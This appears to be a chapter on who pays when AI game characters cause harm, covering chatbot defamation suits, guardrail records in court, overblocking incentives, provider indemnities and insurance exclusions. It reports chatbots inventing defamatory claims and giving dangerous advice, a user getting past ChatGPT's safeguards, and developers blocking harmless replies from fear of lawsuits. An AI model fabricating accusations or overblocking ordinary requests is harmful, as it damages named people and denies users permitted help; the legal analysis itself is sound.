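Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought one of the first American defamation cases over a chatbot's answer. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT generated a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him.

The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for several reasons. The journalist had received warnings from ChatGPT about its limits, soon established that the answer was false, and never published it. Walters had suffered no loss, and he could not show that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone that it knew the statement was false.

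Other claimants may have stronger cases. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025, alleging that Google's AI summaries falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, so it can point to lost sales. Unlike the journalist, those customers apparently believed what they read.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta that April over false claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled in August. Starbuck alleged in his complaint that he had told the company about the errors months before he sued. Such notice makes it much harder for a company to call a later repetition an innocent mistake.

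In a fantasy game, few players would believe a guard who accused a real teacher of theft. The risk is higher for a character presented as a source of facts, such as a museum guide or a sports commentator. A studio should still fix a false statement as soon as the person it names complains, perhaps by blocking the name.

### Guardrails and test records as evidence

In a negligence case, good records can show that a developer was careful. The Georgia court considered OpenAI's efforts to reduce false answers and its warnings to users, and found that Walters had not shown what more a reasonable company would have done. A studio sued over the guard's advice could show the court its written policy, its 300,000 clean tests and the date it last checked the filter.

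Missing guardrails can help a plaintiff's case. In Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a man who says he lost his career, ministry and home after using ChatGPT accuses OpenAI of putting profits ahead of necessary guardrails and failing to warn customers. If competitors already use a filter that would have stopped the reply, a studio without one will have trouble explaining why. A plaintiff can easily make that comparison using the prices and miss rates of public classifiers.

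Records can also prove that a company knew about a danger. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms. Both sides rely on data from the same safety systems. A classifier that detects a crisis but triggers no response may be worse for its owner in court than having no classifier. That is a reason to connect it to a helpline rather than switch it off.

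The same goes for tests. If a studio finds that the guard gives dangerous advice in 12 of 10,000 conversations and releases him unchanged, a lawyer will show the jury that number. Avoiding tests for this reason would be unwise, especially in the EU. A court there can order a studio to disclose the evidence it holds, and a studio that never tested for an obvious danger has nothing to rebut a presumption against it.

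A studio is better off recording both each failure and what it did in response. "We found 12 failures, changed the filter, ran 10,000 new conversations and found none" describes a careful company. US federal courts generally don't allow a later fix as proof that the original product was defective or its maker negligent, so a studio has little reason to delay a repair for fear of how it will look.

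Under the EU directive's strict liability rules, a studio can't win just by showing that it was careful. It may still be able to show from its records that the guard was as safe as people were entitled to expect, or that the bad reply didn't cause the injury. But if the guard told a child to mix dangerous chemicals, that answer would be unsafe however many tests the guard had passed.

Under these duties, the studio can still delete conversations after 24 hours, as suggested earlier for privacy, as long as it stops deleting relevant ones once it expects a lawsuit. It should therefore keep any conversation that a player reports as the cause of an injury.

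### Whether the threat of lawsuits makes products safer

The case for liability is that the developer chooses the precautions, so the developer should pay for the harm. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed the idea in 1947 as a formula for negligence. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm.

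Suppose a better filter would cost the studio $200,000 and prevent an average of two injuries each year, with each injury causing $150,000 of harm. The filter prevents $300,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. If the studio has to compensate everyone it injures, it will save money by buying the filter, and no regulator has to specify which filter to use.

Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the *Garcia* case, hopes the ruling will force Silicon Valley to slow down. Stanciuc quotes a Green member of the European Parliament on the same point: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

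#### Harms that nobody sues over

If only one in five victims sues, the studio expects to pay $60,000 a year, and skipping the $200,000 filter becomes cheaper. Many victims won't realize they have a claim, and others can't prove what the guard told them because the studio kept no log.

Small harms are even less likely to reach a court. In the hypothetical game, 10 bad replies a day get past the filter, or 3,650 a year. If each caused a player $5 worth of distress, the total harm would be $18,250 a year, but a player would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over $5.

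Class actions can combine small claims, and a minimum award such as SB 243's $1,000 per violation makes an individual claim worth bringing. Public prosecutors can also act on everyone's behalf. Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these cases with the states' earlier claims against Meta. States can't sue over every game, so they will mostly pursue large companies.

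#### Studios that can't pay

A studio with $50,000 in the bank can't lose much more than $50,000. Suppose its character has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the studio's expected loss is only about $500. It has no financial reason to spend $5,000 on a precaution that would prevent the injury, and a family that won in court would recover little more than $50,000.

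Allowing the family to sue the model provider as well would help with both problems. The provider could pay damages, and it would have a reason to check what small customers build and cut off careless ones, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma teddy bear. But a provider liable for every customer's product might refuse to serve small studios, or make them use a filter so strict that it blocks even a fictional villain's threats.

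#### Blocking too much

Developers may also respond to lawsuits by blocking far too much. A player who inhales gas can sue, but one whose harmless question about poisons in a detective story goes unanswered normally can't. Section 230 separately protects services that remove material in good faith. Developers therefore risk little by overblocking, apart from losing bored players.

In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30 stops seven more bad replies a day but blocks about 40,000 more good ones. A legal department afraid of lawsuits might insist on that change even if the seven were only insults. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the larger worry that plaintiffs' lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though it also suggests that early victories like *Garcia* may give families false hope.

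The risk of excessive blocking is greatest where the law is vague, because developers who can't tell how much safety is enough tend to add more. Negligence law can reduce this risk when courts weigh a precaution's drawbacks, including the good replies it would block. The EU's limits on which kinds of damage can be compensated also help. A studio that knows it won't owe compensation for an insult alone can let its villains insult players and spend its money on preventing replies that could lead to serious injury.

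## Dividing the risk by contract and insurance

Suppose a court awards $500,000 to the family of the girl who mixed cleaning products on the guard's advice. Contracts and insurance largely determine who pays and whether there is enough money to cover the award.

### The chain of contracts

The studio has separate contracts with the model provider, the store, and its players. The company that writes each contract usually shifts risk to the other party, often through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages.

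A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, since replaced, made customers solely responsible for judging whether output suited their purpose and required them to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their applications. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires a narrower indemnity, for claims about the customer's inputs or about uses that break Anthropic's rules. But it also leaves customers to decide "where human review is appropriate". A studio that runs a live AI character accepts that responsibility knowing that nobody can review the character's replies before users see them.

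Both companies generally limit their liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months. According to ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, OpenAI kept this cap in its terms dated 1 January 2026. If a studio paid $12,000 in the year before a model ruined its launch, it could normally recover at most $12,000, and nothing for lost profits. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so a studio could owe its provider far more than it paid for the model.

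Stores and platforms add their own terms. Steam developers promise Valve that their games contain nothing infringing, and ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Roblox's users agree to indemnify Roblox. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause against an ordinary consumer, especially a child.

The girl's family never signed the studio's agreement with its provider, so the agreement's cap doesn't limit what they can claim. If they sued the provider and won, the provider would have to pay them and then try to recover the money from the studio, which might not have it.

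### What model providers promise to pay

Model providers' indemnities mostly cover intellectual property claims. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies API customers against claims that the output infringes someone else's rights. Anthropic makes a similar promise, which extends to claims about its training data. Neither indemnity covers injuries, defamation or offensive replies.

OpenAI withdraws its indemnity if the customer or its users disabled, ignored or didn't use the relevant filters or safety features. It also excludes output that the customer has modified or used with another company's products. Read literally, that exclusion would leave almost every game without cover, because the guard's words normally pass through a game engine and often through another company's voice model.

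Anthropic's indemnity also excludes combinations, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination. If the guard recites a poem that the model memorized in training, the game engine didn't cause the infringement, so the indemnity should still apply. A studio using OpenAI's models should ask the company to confirm in writing how it treats games.

Anthropic doesn't cover claims that arise from a customer's inputs, so a designer who tells the model to talk like a famous film wizard may not be covered if that persona leads to a claim. Both companies exclude claims over the use of output as a trademark in trade, and claims where the customer should have known about the infringement.

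OpenAI offers no indemnity for beta services or for Prompt-to-Voice, a tool that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. ConductAtlas' *API Indemnity Exclusion Known Infringement* records the voice exclusion as new on 17 October. The indemnity could therefore cover the guard's script but not his voice.

### Microsoft's conditions

Microsoft (2024) said in its Customer Copyright Commitment that it would defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI products and pay any judgment or settlement, provided the customers used the products' built-in guardrails and filters.

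Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what that means for customers of its Azure OpenAI Service. A studio whose guard speaks freely would probably have to do the following:

- Include an instruction in the system prompt not to infringe copyright.
- Test the product for output that copies other people's material, deal with any significant copying, and keep a report.
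- Set the filter for protected text to block matches.
- Set the filter for jailbreaks to block as well.

If someone sues, the studio has to give Microsoft the report and show that it met the requirements. This gives the studio a financial reason to keep the test records that Valve doesn't ask for.

Microsoft also offers an asynchronous filter, which lets text reach the user before the check finishes. Microsoft doesn't cover protected text that this filter flags afterwards. A studio that uses it to make speech faster therefore pays for any copyright claims over song lyrics that reach users before they are flagged. The studio can stay covered if it holds back each sentence until the check finishes.

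These conditions cover only copyright. Microsoft's list doesn't require filters for hate or sexual content, though its separate code of conduct still applies. The list also has no additional filter requirements for image generators, which is surprising given how readily they reproduce famous characters.

### Provider rules on children

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement barred customers from letting minors use its services without a parent's consent. A customer who broke that rule lost the agreement's protection against claims for indirect losses.

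Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes developers responsible for safeguards on their own products and requires additional safeguards if minors talk directly to Anthropic's models. These can include age checks, filtering and monitoring. Anthropic monitors use of its models for violations, but a studio that ignored the rules might still have to compensate both the injured girl and Anthropic.

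Such rules help a provider act against a careless customer, as OpenAI did when it suspended the maker of the Kumma bear, but they don't compensate a child who has already been hurt.

### What ordinary insurance covered

Many businesses buy commercial general liability insurance. One part covers bodily injury and property damage, and another covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Technology companies often add errors and omissions insurance, for mistakes in their products and services, and cyber insurance, for events such as data breaches.

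Until recently, most of these policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer that covered bodily injury would have struggled to refuse the girl's claim just because a model wrote the advice. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes how insurers are now narrowing this unintended cover, sometimes by changing definitions rather than adding an obvious exclusion. Cyber policies have changed least, but they were never well suited to covering harmful dialogue.

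Whether insurance covers a claim can also depend on how a lawyer describes it. If the guard reveals one player's secrets to another, the lawyer could call it a privacy breach or a faulty product. Fenwick warns that each policy may cover only part of such a loss because the policies have different exclusions.

### The generative-AI exclusions of 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it made available three generative-AI exclusions that insurers can choose to add to general liability policies.

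| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Under CG 40 48, a studio would lose cover if the guard defamed a teacher, but not if he injured a child. Under CG 40 47, it would lose cover in both cases.

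Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses, which plainly includes an AI character. The exclusion might also apply to other products, because the harm only has to arise out of generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and loses cover for a later claim connected with it. According to Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, the definitions in these exclusions don't distinguish a company's own AI tools from services it buys. A studio is therefore unlikely to avoid the exclusion by renting the guard's model.

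#### How common the exclusions are

Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions by 31 July, of which 2,369 were in force. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed exclusions by April. These filings don't establish the title's claim about thousands of policies, because a filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show how many customers have it.

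*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them. In September, most insurers' wording still didn't address AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A studio therefore can't assume that its policy covers AI or excludes it, and has to read the policy at every renewal.

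Errors and omissions insurance may not fill the gap. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies too. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions and other lines of insurance, which applies even to a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. No leading case has yet settled how broadly courts will read any of these exclusions.

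Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might refuse to insure a business at all if they couldn't exclude a risk they can't price. That is a fair point for a studio whose AI character is a small part of its game, since it can still insure its office and its other products. It helps a studio much less when the character is the whole game, because the exclusion then applies to the game itself.

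### Policies that require certification

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. One kind depends on AIUC-1, a standard that a startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed to certify AI agents. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* describes 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Testing includes thousands of simulated attacks, and the controls depend on what each agent can do.

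In February, ElevenLabs (2026), the company behind Darth Vader's voice in Fortnite, announced that it was the first to go live with an insurance policy backed by the standard. The announcement describes voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, and gives the example of an agent that tells a customer something false. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial loss from such errors and from data leaks, and is backed by traditional insurers.

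A policy limited to those losses wouldn't help the injured girl. There also seem to be no published limits, prices or claims figures, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the policy provides or whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

The standard's independence is also questionable. AIUC benefits when companies seek certificates, and ElevenLabs holds a certificate while advising on the standard's voice requirements. AIUC partly modelled its approach on Moody's credit ratings. Issuers paid Moody's to rate their securities, and it gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. Insurers that have to cover the losses have a stronger reason to be strict, provided they examine the tests themselves.

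### A claim for $500,000

The following example compares the girl's injury with a copyright claim of the same size, brought after the guard sings a protected song. It makes these assumptions:

- Each claim costs $500,000, including legal fees, and is aimed only at the studio.
- The studio has $50,000.
- Its general liability policy has a $1 million limit and no deductible.
- A hypothetical AI policy covers both claims up to $1 million, after the studio pays the first $25,000.

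| The studio's protection | Copyright claim | Injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright indemnity, all conditions met | Provider pays $500,000 | Studio owes $500,000 |
| Copyright indemnity, required filter switched off | Studio owes $500,000 | Studio owes $500,000 |
| General liability policy without an AI exclusion | Studio probably owes $500,000 | Insurer pays $500,000 |
| General liability policy with CG 40 47 | Studio owes $500,000 | Studio owes $500,000 |
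| Dedicated AI policy | Insurer pays $475,000; studio pays $25,000 | Insurer pays $475,000; studio pays $25,000 |

General liability policies usually cover copyright infringement only in advertising, so the studio probably pays for the song. Wherever the table lists the studio as owing $500,000, the studio can pay only $50,000. The other $450,000 goes unpaid unless the claimant can also sue a party with more money.

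A studio with only $50,000 to lose may have no financial reason to buy the AI policy, even though that policy looks best. If the chance of a claim is 1% a year, the studio's expected loss without insurance is $500, while the insurer has to charge more than the $4,750 it expects to pay out. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, as saying that most companies haven't bought AI policies. Stores or model providers that want small studios to carry this insurance will probably have to require it.

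### Whether insurers can act as reviewers

An insurer that covers losses from a filter's mistakes has a good reason to find out how often the filter makes them. It can require test results before it sells a policy, and it can reward improvement. Suppose a better filter cuts the chance of a $475,000 payout from 2% a year to 1%, saving the insurer an average of $4,750 a year. If the insurer passed most of that on as a lower premium, a filter costing $3,000 a year would pay for itself, and the policyholder would have a financial reason to buy it before anyone was injured.

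This depends on knowing the probabilities, and Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have little loss history to work from. If an insurer covered 100 similar studios for a year and had no claims, the 3/*n* rule used for clean tests would still allow a claim rate of up to 3%, so the expected payout per studio could be anywhere from almost nothing to $14,250. Test results can narrow that range somewhat.

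Shared models create a bigger problem. Lyons warns that AI can turn an isolated error into thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 studios, each with a 1% annual chance of a $475,000 claim. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and will get more than 18 less than once a century on average. But if every studio rents the same model, and a bad update has a 1% annual chance of causing a claim against all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $475 million in a bad one. The average cost is $4.75 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $475 million loss.

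An insurer can limit how many of its customers use one model, or cap its total payout for a single faulty update. The limit would push some studios toward less common and possibly worse models, and the cap would leave some injured people unpaid in the year when the most people needed the money.

Certificates also go out of date when models change, and Epic replaced the model behind Fortnite's characters within months. An insurer could require notice and new tests after each change. A studio that rents its model would then need a version that the provider won't change, because an update the studio didn't choose could leave it uninsured.

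Insurers could become useful reviewers of dangerous advice, defamation and copying. But even a well-informed insurer has little financial reason to look for slurs and other harm that players usually can't sue over, so a studio can't rely on insurers to catch offensive dialogue.
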